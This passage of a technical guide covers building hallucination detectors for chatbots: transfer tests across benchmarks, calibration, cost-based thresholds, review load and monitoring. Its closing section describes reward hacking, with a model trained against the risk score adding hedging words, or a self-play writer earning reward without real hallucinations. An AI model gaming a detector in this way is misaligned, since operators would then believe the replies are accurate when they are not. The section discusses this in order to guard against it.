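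| HaluEval task | ROC-AUC of the weighted average | Weight on the inference score |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.873 | 0.4 |
| Dialogue | 0.749 | 0.9 |
| Summarisation | 0.574 | 0.3 |

Faujdar and Kadvani chose new weights and thresholds for each task, so they didn't test frozen weights. The best mixture differed greatly between tasks. Weights carried over from question answering would probably have done worse on dialogue, where the best mixture gave the inference score more than twice as much weight. On summaries, none of the five methods scored above 0.574. The summaries contain small false details in otherwise faithful text, which hardly affect a comparison of whole texts. The inference model also received only the first 800 characters of each source, so it often couldn't have found the contradiction.

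On HaluEval, answers that overlapped more with the source were more likely to be hallucinated, although more overlap should mean less risk. Faujdar and Kadvani attribute this to false answers that stay on topic. Length probably also plays a part, at least for ROUGE-L. For example, if a source has 100 words, a correct answer might have two words that both appear in it, and a false answer might have twelve words, six of which appear there in the same order. The correct answer would have a ROUGE-L score of 2 × 2/102, or 0.04, and the false one would have 2 × 6/112, or 0.11. HaluEval's false answers to questions tend to be longer, so a measure meant to detect support from the source can reward length instead. On a dataset where correct and false answers are equally long, the weight from HaluEval would have the wrong sign or no predictive value.

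*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) tests frozen weights more directly, by training detectors on one of two collections of news articles, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, and testing them on the other. A detector based on the share of word sequences in the summary that don't occur in the article had an F1 of 0.78 on CNN/Daily Mail, but 0.42 on XSum with the same weights. A similarity score based on text embeddings also fell to around chance.

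Flagging every summary in a balanced set gives an F1 of 0.67, so 0.42 on XSum suggests that the threshold was badly placed for that dataset. XSum's one-sentence summaries rephrase articles more freely than CNN/Daily Mail's bullet points, which would change how many new word sequences even a faithful summary contains. F1 alone doesn't measure how well the scores still rank hallucinated summaries above faithful ones.

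Among the studies cited here, these simple baselines are the only features of visible text that researchers clearly fitted on one dataset and then tested unchanged on another. TRACT's fixed formula for wording and layout comes close, although its weights may suit the four problem sets it was tested on. None of these studies built a score from turn number, hedging and user corrections and then tested it with the same weights on a different collection of chats. The failures of internal-state detectors are a good reason to run that test, but we can't infer its result from them.

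### Where detectors have transferred

In the same news experiment, O'Neill and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the activations of Gemma-2 9B as it processed an article followed by a summary. The probe lost very little accuracy when they moved it between CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, whereas the overlap features failed on the same texts. However, GPT-4.1 models wrote both the true and the false sentences in both datasets, following the same instructions. The probe may have learned to recognise how these models invent details on request. That ability would transfer well between these datasets but might not help detect accidental hallucinations.

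*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* provides stronger evidence, because the models produced the hallucinations themselves. Its entity probes mark invented names, dates and citations in long replies. The researchers trained them mainly on prompts asking for detailed accounts of many subjects, including biographies and court cases. For Llama-3.3 70B, a linear probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.867 on new prompts of this kind and 0.873 on HealthBench, a set of medical prompts not used in its training. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers, reached only 0.60 on HealthBench.

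The same probe scored 0.864 on competition mathematics, which is surprising because there are few names or dates to get wrong. Length could have contributed to this result. The probe's score for a whole solution is the highest score of any token in it, so longer solutions have more chances of a high score, and difficult problems tend to produce both long solutions and errors. Comparing solutions of equal length would show whether length contributed.

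Probes trained on short quiz answers scored about 0.10 lower on long replies than probes trained on long replies, however many examples they received. Training on long replies transferred better, and those probes came within 0.05 of the quiz-trained ones on quiz answers. Most public benchmarks consist of short answers because they are easy to label, so weights fitted on such a benchmark may work poorly on a chatbot that writes several paragraphs.

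Vaddi and Vaddi cite another success, an earlier study by Marks and Tegmark, in which probes trained on simple factual statements also worked on more complex ones in similar areas of knowledge. But small changes in wording can still make such probes fail. Dubanowska and colleagues describe work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that SAPLMA's accuracy dropped to chance when they added negations to the test sentences. SAPLMA had apparently learned to detect something like "true and without a negation", which works as well as detecting truth on the original sentences.

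The successful tests either had a narrower target than "hallucination" in general or used data that resembled the training set. An invented citation is the same kind of error in a medical reply as in a legal one, whereas RAGTruth's tasks, arithmetic and moral judgements involve very different errors. Consistent labels also helped. The entity study labelled both its training replies and its medical test by having Claude search the web for each name or date. A human checker agreed with this procedure on only 84% of 50 examples, but the definition of an error stayed the same. A builder can narrow the target in the same way by fitting a separate score for unsupported specifics instead of one score for every kind of conflict.

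### How to run a transfer test

The builder needs several labelled datasets that differ in task, model and source. The simplest procedure is to leave out one dataset, fit the weights on the rest, freeze them and score the dataset left out, then repeat this for each of the other datasets. The dataset left out must play no part in any choice the builder makes, as in nested cross-validation. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend the same test for detectors without trained weights, because people still tune those detectors' settings.

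The builder needs to decide in advance which averages and standard deviations to use when standardising the features. If they come from the training datasets, the test shows how the score would perform on the first day of use. Recalculating them from unlabelled replies in the new dataset is also legitimate, provided the operator will have such replies before going live. Recalculation can correct for a change in a feature's spread, such as when a chatbot's replies all have nearly the same length, but not for a reversal in the feature's relationship to hallucination.

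Two more invented benchmarks, C and D, extend the earlier example. Each has 200 hallucinated and 200 sound replies. The gap for specifics is 0.6 on C and 0.5 on D, and the gap for hedges is 0.2 on C and −0.1 on D.

| Benchmark left out | Weights from the other three (95% interval) | Specifics only | Equal weights | Refitted on the benchmark itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 (0.62 to 0.72) | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
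| B | 0.54 (0.48 to 0.60) | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.66 (0.61 to 0.71) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| D | 0.63 (0.58 to 0.68) | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The results with frozen weights average about 0.63, but on B the detector may be no better than chance, so the builder should report every benchmark separately. The intervals account only for sampling error within each benchmark, not for how the detector's performance might differ on a fifth one. The spread of the four results, from 0.54 to 0.67, is a better guide to that uncertainty than any single interval.

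Specifics predict hallucination in the same direction on all four benchmarks, while hedging changes direction. Specifics alone do at least as well as the frozen pair on each one. The builder checks stability by calculating each feature's gap and its interval separately in every training dataset, and keeps the feature if the gap has the same direction in every dataset where the interval excludes zero. A feature that changes direction between tasks may still be useful with a separate weight for each task, if the program can recognise the task in live use.

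Equal weights are a useful comparison because, as Dawes found, they can match fitted weights when training data are scarce. In the table, they do well on A and badly on B because they raise the risk score for more hedging, and more hedging means more risk only on A. The builder should also test a rule that uses only the task or topic, as Dubanowska and colleagues did with RAGTruth. If that rule does as well as the detector, the transfer test shows only that some tasks remain harder than others.

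Even if the weights do well on every public benchmark, they haven't been tested on the operator's own chatbot. The last step is to label a random sample of its replies, refit the weights on the replies from some conversations, and compare the refitted weights with the frozen ones on the rest. The test is stricter if it uses later conversations than the refitting did, because models and users change.

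The number of labels needed depends on how rare hallucinations are. With equal numbers of hallucinated and sound replies, about 86 of each are needed for a measured gap of 0.3 standard deviations between the two groups to have a 95% interval that excludes zero. If 3% of live replies are hallucinated, a random sample needs about 1,470 replies, about 44 of them hallucinated. This sample is large enough to check the direction of one moderately useful feature, but too small to fit ten new weights with any confidence.

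With so few local labels, the builder can refit the weights by penalising changes from their frozen values, instead of shrinking them all towards zero. The weights of features with clear local evidence then change, and the others stay near their old values. If the frozen weights already rank local replies well, the builder can keep them and recalibrate the scores, because the old threshold often doesn't work on new data even when the ranking does.

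## Setting a threshold and running the detector

Once the weights rank a chatbot's replies well, the operator has to decide which scores are high enough to act on. That depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose a reply has a probability *p* of being hallucinated, a false alarm costs *f* and a miss costs *m*. Flagging the reply costs (1 − *p*) × *f* on average, because the flag is wrong only if the reply is sound. Leaving it alone costs *p* × *m*. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

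*p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*)

With costs of 1 and 9, the threshold is 0.10, so the operator should flag a reply even if it is 85% likely to be sound. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the rule for classifiers in general and compares this to a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The rule assumes that *p* is a calibrated probability, that a flag prevents the harm, that reviewers have time for every flag, and that correct decisions cost nothing. The last assumption is often false but easy to drop. If a reviewer spends the same effort on every flagged reply, flagging costs 1 whether or not the reply is hallucinated, and saves 9 if it is, so the threshold becomes 1/9, or about 0.11.

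Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. In a well-known dataset on German loans, refusing a good borrower costs 1, for the lost profit, and refusing a bad one costs 0, although the bank has the same money after either refusal. For a chatbot that withholds answers, a consistent starting point is a user who has no answer. Withholding then has a value of 0, showing a true answer gains *v*, showing a false one does harm *h*, and the threshold is *v* / (*v* + *h*).

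The harm from an error also differs between replies. A wrong drug dose might do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 0.01, while a wrong film date might do only as much harm as a false alarm, which gives 0.50. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes software that sorts requests by type and lets the operator set a separate threshold for each type.

### Calibrating the score

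Points below the diagonal on a calibration plot mean the scores are too high. If only 10% of replies scored around 0.30 contain hallucinations, a threshold of 0.10 will flag many replies that aren't worth flagging.

The Brier score measures the error of the probabilities as the average squared difference between each reply's risk score and its outcome, which is 1 for a hallucinated reply and 0 for a sound one. A perfect detector gets 0. The ten replies used earlier to illustrate ROC-AUC have a Brier score of 0.19. If all ten were instead scored 0.40, their hallucination rate, the Brier score would be 0.24. Dividing the original scores by 100 keeps their order but worsens the Brier score to 0.40. Comparing a detector with a constant score is essential when hallucinations are rare, because at 3% prevalence a program that scores every reply 0.03 has a Brier score of 0.029 even though it can't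 distinguish hallucinated replies from sound ones.

A well-calibrated score can still be poor at separating hallucinated responses from others. In *HalluScan*, semantic entropy had the smallest average calibration gap of six methods (0.083) but a ROC-AUC of only 0.527. The model's rating of its own answer had the best ROC-AUC (0.688) but a calibration gap of 0.390.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested whether commercial judges supply usable probabilities. They gave 9,852 labelled items from six datasets to OpenAI's gpt-6-sol and five decision models, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and return a probability for each. Most of the judges were overconfident. Gpt-6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. Among the decision models, the dataset accounted for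 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model for 15%. A vendor's calibration figures are therefore a poor guide to the judge's calibration on an operator's own replies.

The remedy is to recalibrate on a random sample of local replies. The builder labels them and fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × (log-odds of the score)

A *b* below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle. For gpt-6-sol, the median *b* across hallucination types was 0.36. With an *a* of zero, that turns a score of 0.90 into 0.69. If the sample contains only a few dozen hallucinations, the builder can fix *b* at 1 and estimate only the shift, *a*. The builder should then check the result on other labelled replies. King and Zeng (2001) show in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events, even with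 thousands of cases, and they provide a correction.

### Correcting for prevalence

If the builder knows how common hallucinations are in live use but has no local labels to recalibrate with, a formula can adjust the score:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of the live prevalence − log-odds of the training prevalence

In the logistic regression example, a model trained on a balanced set gave reply A log-odds of 2.5, a score of 0.92. The log-odds of 50% are 0 and those of 3% are −3.48, so correcting from a 50% hallucination rate to a 3% rate lowers A's log-odds by 3.48 to −0.98, a probability of 0.27. The same correction lowers reply B's score from 0.21 to 0.008. With a threshold of 0.10, the operator flags A and not B. Leaving the scores uncorrected and raising the threshold to 0.78 would give the same flags.

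Elkan proves an equivalent formula, assuming that only the prevalence has changed. This means that both hallucinated and sound replies in live use must resemble their counterparts in the training set. The assumption fails if, for example, prevalence has dropped because a new model no longer makes obvious mistakes, or if users have started asking more maths questions, which changes the replies as well as the error rate.

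The way the builder collected the training replies can break the assumption too. King and Zeng require a random sample, or all the cases, within each class. Their example of a bad design compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The two groups also differ in whether they seek medical care, and adjusting for prevalence doesn't remove that difference. The hallucinations in HaluEval that were written on request create a similar problem.

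If the prevalence is uncertain, so is the corrected score. Reply A's probability is 0.16 if the true prevalence is 1.5% instead of 3%, and 0.44 if it is 6%. A labelled local sample is better than this formula whenever the operator can collect one.

### The review load

If 3% of 10,000 replies contain hallucinations, the earlier detector, with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%, catches 210 of them, misses 90 and raises 1,940 false alarms. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each of the 2,150 flagged replies needs about 108 hours, or about half an hour for each hallucination found.

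Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs. The table compares that setting with a stricter one, which has 17% recall and a 1% false positive rate, like the invented detector in the sample report.

| Policy | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 9 | Total cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 300 | 0 | 2,700 | 6,000 |
| Stricter threshold | 51 | 249 | 97 | 2,338 | 5,077 |
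| Looser threshold | 210 | 90 | 1,940 | 2,750 | 3,740 |
| Flag everything | 300 | 0 | 9,700 | 9,700 | 9,700 |

If a miss is as bad as 9 false alarms, the looser threshold is slightly worse than having no detector. Moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one catches 159 more hallucinations but adds 1,843 false alarms. That is nearly 12 false alarms for each additional hallucination caught, and catching one is worth only 9. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the looser threshold is the best of the four options.

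Two detectors with similar accuracy can make very different errors, so the better choice can depend on how common hallucinations are. On RAGTruth, Liu, Xue and colleagues found that gpt-6-sol and a decision model named pplx had almost the same balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated replies and the share of sound replies that a detector classifies correctly. But pplx missed 31.5% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3.2% of sound replies, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. If a false flag counts as 1 and a missed hallucination as 9, the errors in 10,000 replies at RAGTruth's prevalence of 35% would total about 10,200 for pplx and 3,700 for gpt-6-sol. At 3% prevalence, pplx would have the lower total, at about 1,200 compared with 3,000 for gpt-6-sol.

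Some operators don't have known costs but do know how many replies they can review. If reviewers can read 200 of every 10,000 replies, the threshold is the score that the top 2% exceed. To limit false alarms instead, the builder can follow *IdeaLens* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated ideas in writing. *IdeaLens* sets the threshold for a 1% false positive rate at the score that 1% of known human documents exceed. It sets such a threshold only when the calibration sample is large enough to expect at least 25 false positives, so a 1% limit would need at least 2,500 replies known to be sound. *IdeaLens* also measures the actual false positive rate on every new dataset, because the rate may change.

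### One threshold for several subjects

*HalluScan* shows how badly a shared threshold can fit different subjects. It covers 600 answers from four small open-weight models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) to three question sets. The hallucination rate was 93% on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, 74% on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The six detectors used sampling, self-rating, judge models, language inference or retrieved evidence, not conversation features. The study chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on each question set and applied them to all three. The last row shows the F1 from flagging every answer, calculated from the hallucination rates.

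| Threshold chosen on | F1 on ARC-Challenge | F1 on Natural Questions | F1 on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| No threshold: flag everything | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Thresholds from the two error-prone sets were almost useless on ARC-Challenge, where even the set's own threshold reached an F1 of just 0.19. These figures are very imprecise, though, because only five of the set's 200 answers were hallucinated. Flagging every answer scores higher than the thresholds transferred between the other two sets, so their apparently good transfer means little. A low enough threshold flags every answer, so the search for the best F1 should have found at least 0.96 on TruthfulQA and doesn't seem to have worked properly.

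The study's advice to set a separate threshold for each subject is sound, but the thresholds should be based on calibrated probabilities and the harm each kind of error does. F1 ignores how harmful a miss is. Setting a minimum precision on a benchmark is no safer, because precision falls when hallucinations are rarer. Goswami and Kurra chose the threshold with the best F1 among those with a precision of at least 0.70 on HaluEval, where half the replies are hallucinated. Their threshold for summaries was 0.377. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be about 7% if only 3% of summaries were hallucinated.

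### What a flag can trigger

The right threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged reply. The table uses invented numbers, on a scale where an unflagged hallucination does 100 units of harm. Running the automatic source check counts as 1 unit of harm and prevents 80% of the harm from a hallucination. Human review counts as 10 units and prevents 90%. A warning prevents half the harm but does 5 units of harm through lost trust when the reply is sound. Withholding the answer prevents all of the harm but does 40 units if the answer was true. The last column gives the expected reduction in harm for Reply A, whose corrected probability was 0.27.

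| Action | Cost if the reply is sound | Net saving if it is hallucinated | Threshold | Expected saving for Reply A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source check | 1 | 79 | 0.01 | 20.6 |
| Human review | 10 | 80 | 0.11 | 14.3 |
| Warning | 5 | 50 | 0.09 | 9.9 |
| Withheld answer | 40 | 100 | 0.29 | −2.2 |

An automatic source check is the natural first response to a flag because a false alarm does little harm and the user may never notice it. But the check needs a source that covers the subject. Human review can handle harder cases, but few users will wait for it, so it suits reports and emails better than live chat. Warnings are easy to add, but if nine out of ten are wrong, users will probably learn to ignore them. An operator should withhold an answer only when the probability of hallucination is high or an error could do serious damage.

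A second automatic check can also be limited to uncertain cases. Liu, Xue and colleagues had their most accurate decision model judge every case first, then sent the cases it was least confident about to another model. This raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points for factual contradictions, fabricated facts and conflicts with a source. The gain was largest when the first model sent on 20% to 30% of cases, and smaller when it sent more. The second model didn't help with contradictions within a reply. It also can't correct the first model's confident errors, because it never receives those cases.

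### HaluGate's first stage

HaluGate saves work by checking only some replies. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, describes it as a detector for replies based on tool results, such as a database record. Its first stage is a small classifier that reads only the user's prompt. The classifier exempts requests for a poem or help with code and sends questions such as "When was Einstein born?" to the next stage. There, one model marks the words in the reply that the tool result doesn't support, and a language-inference model sorts those words into contradictions, unverifiable claims and false alarms.

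The developers claim that the first stage gives a 72.2% efficiency gain when about 35% of queries need no fact check, but these two figures are hard to reconcile. They report median times of 12 milliseconds for the first stage and 64 for the rest. Running the first stage on every query and the rest on only 65% would cut the average time from 64 to about 54 milliseconds, a saving of 16%. Longer documents would raise the saving towards 35%, but it could reach 72% only if the skipped queries would have taken much longer to check than the others.

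The classifier's reported accuracy of 96.4% also needs to be checked on real traffic. Its training prompts came from question-answering benchmarks for one class and from story, code and instruction collections for the other, so it may have learned to tell the collections apart. The detector doesn't run on replies that the classifier skips, so if the classifier skips 5% of hallucinated replies, a detector with 70% recall on the rest will catch only 66.5% of the total.

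HaluGate can't check a factual reply without a tool result, so it labels the reply as unverified. When it finds a problem, the operator can have it block the reply, put a warning in the text, attach a label for other software to read, or just record the result. Recording alone is a good way to start with any detector because the operator can measure its errors before they affect users.

### Monitoring the detector

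Labels for flagged replies show only how many flags are correct. To estimate how many hallucinations the detector misses, the operator must also label a random sample of unflagged replies.

In the example of 10,000 replies, the detector flags 2,150 and leaves 7,850. Suppose annotators find 20 hallucinations in a sample of 200 flagged replies and 6 in a sample of 500 unflagged ones. Scaling up gives about 215 hallucinations caught and 94 missed, so the estimated recall is 70%. But the estimate of missed hallucinations is based on only six cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 35 to 205. That puts recall between 51% and 86%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the flagged sample. A second annotator should check all six cases, because an annotator who misjudged only 2% of sound replies would add about ten false cases to the unflagged sample.

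The operator can get more from the same number of labels by checking a larger share of the unflagged replies that score just below the threshold, where most misses are likely to be. The operator must then weight each labelled reply by the number of replies it represents. Annotators should judge the chatbot's original text, not a version that a source check has already corrected.

Operators need new labels whenever the model, system prompt or retrieval system changes, because the change can alter both the prevalence of hallucinations and the features. They also need new labels when any language model that extracts features changes. A sudden rise or fall in the share of replies flagged is an early warning that needs no labels, but a steady share doesn't prove that the detector still works. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, recommends reporting the source of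 the labels, the calibration method and the rule for combining scores alongside a detector's result. Operators who keep the same record can tell whether a change in recall came from the chatbot or from the measurement.

### When the score becomes a target

A risk score can stop working if someone uses it to train or select replies. In the logistic regression example, each hedging word lowers the score. Adding eight of them to Reply A would cut its corrected probability from 0.27 to 0.08, below the threshold of 0.10, without removing any false claims. A model rewarded for low scores could learn to add hedging words. A person who writes the chatbot's instructions could learn to ask for them if their manager tracks the share of replies flagged. Choosing the lowest-scoring of several drafts would also favor hedging, even without any training.

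Developers have met this problem with other kinds of detector. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, warns against penalising a model for the share of its claims that are false. If two of ten claims are false, adding ten true but trivial ones halves the rate from 20% to 10% without correcting either error. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trained one model to write hallucinations that a detector would find hard to catch. When its reward came only through the detector, the writing model could earn it without producing real hallucinations, which put wrong labels into the detector's training data. The researchers therefore added a check that each claim contradicts the source before the writing model can earn that reward.

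The operator's best protection is a measure that nobody optimises, such as the hallucination rate that human annotators find in a random sample of replies. If the average risk score halves but that rate stays at 3%, the chatbot has learned to avoid the features without becoming more accurate. The builder then needs to refit the weights on new replies and stop using the score as a reward.
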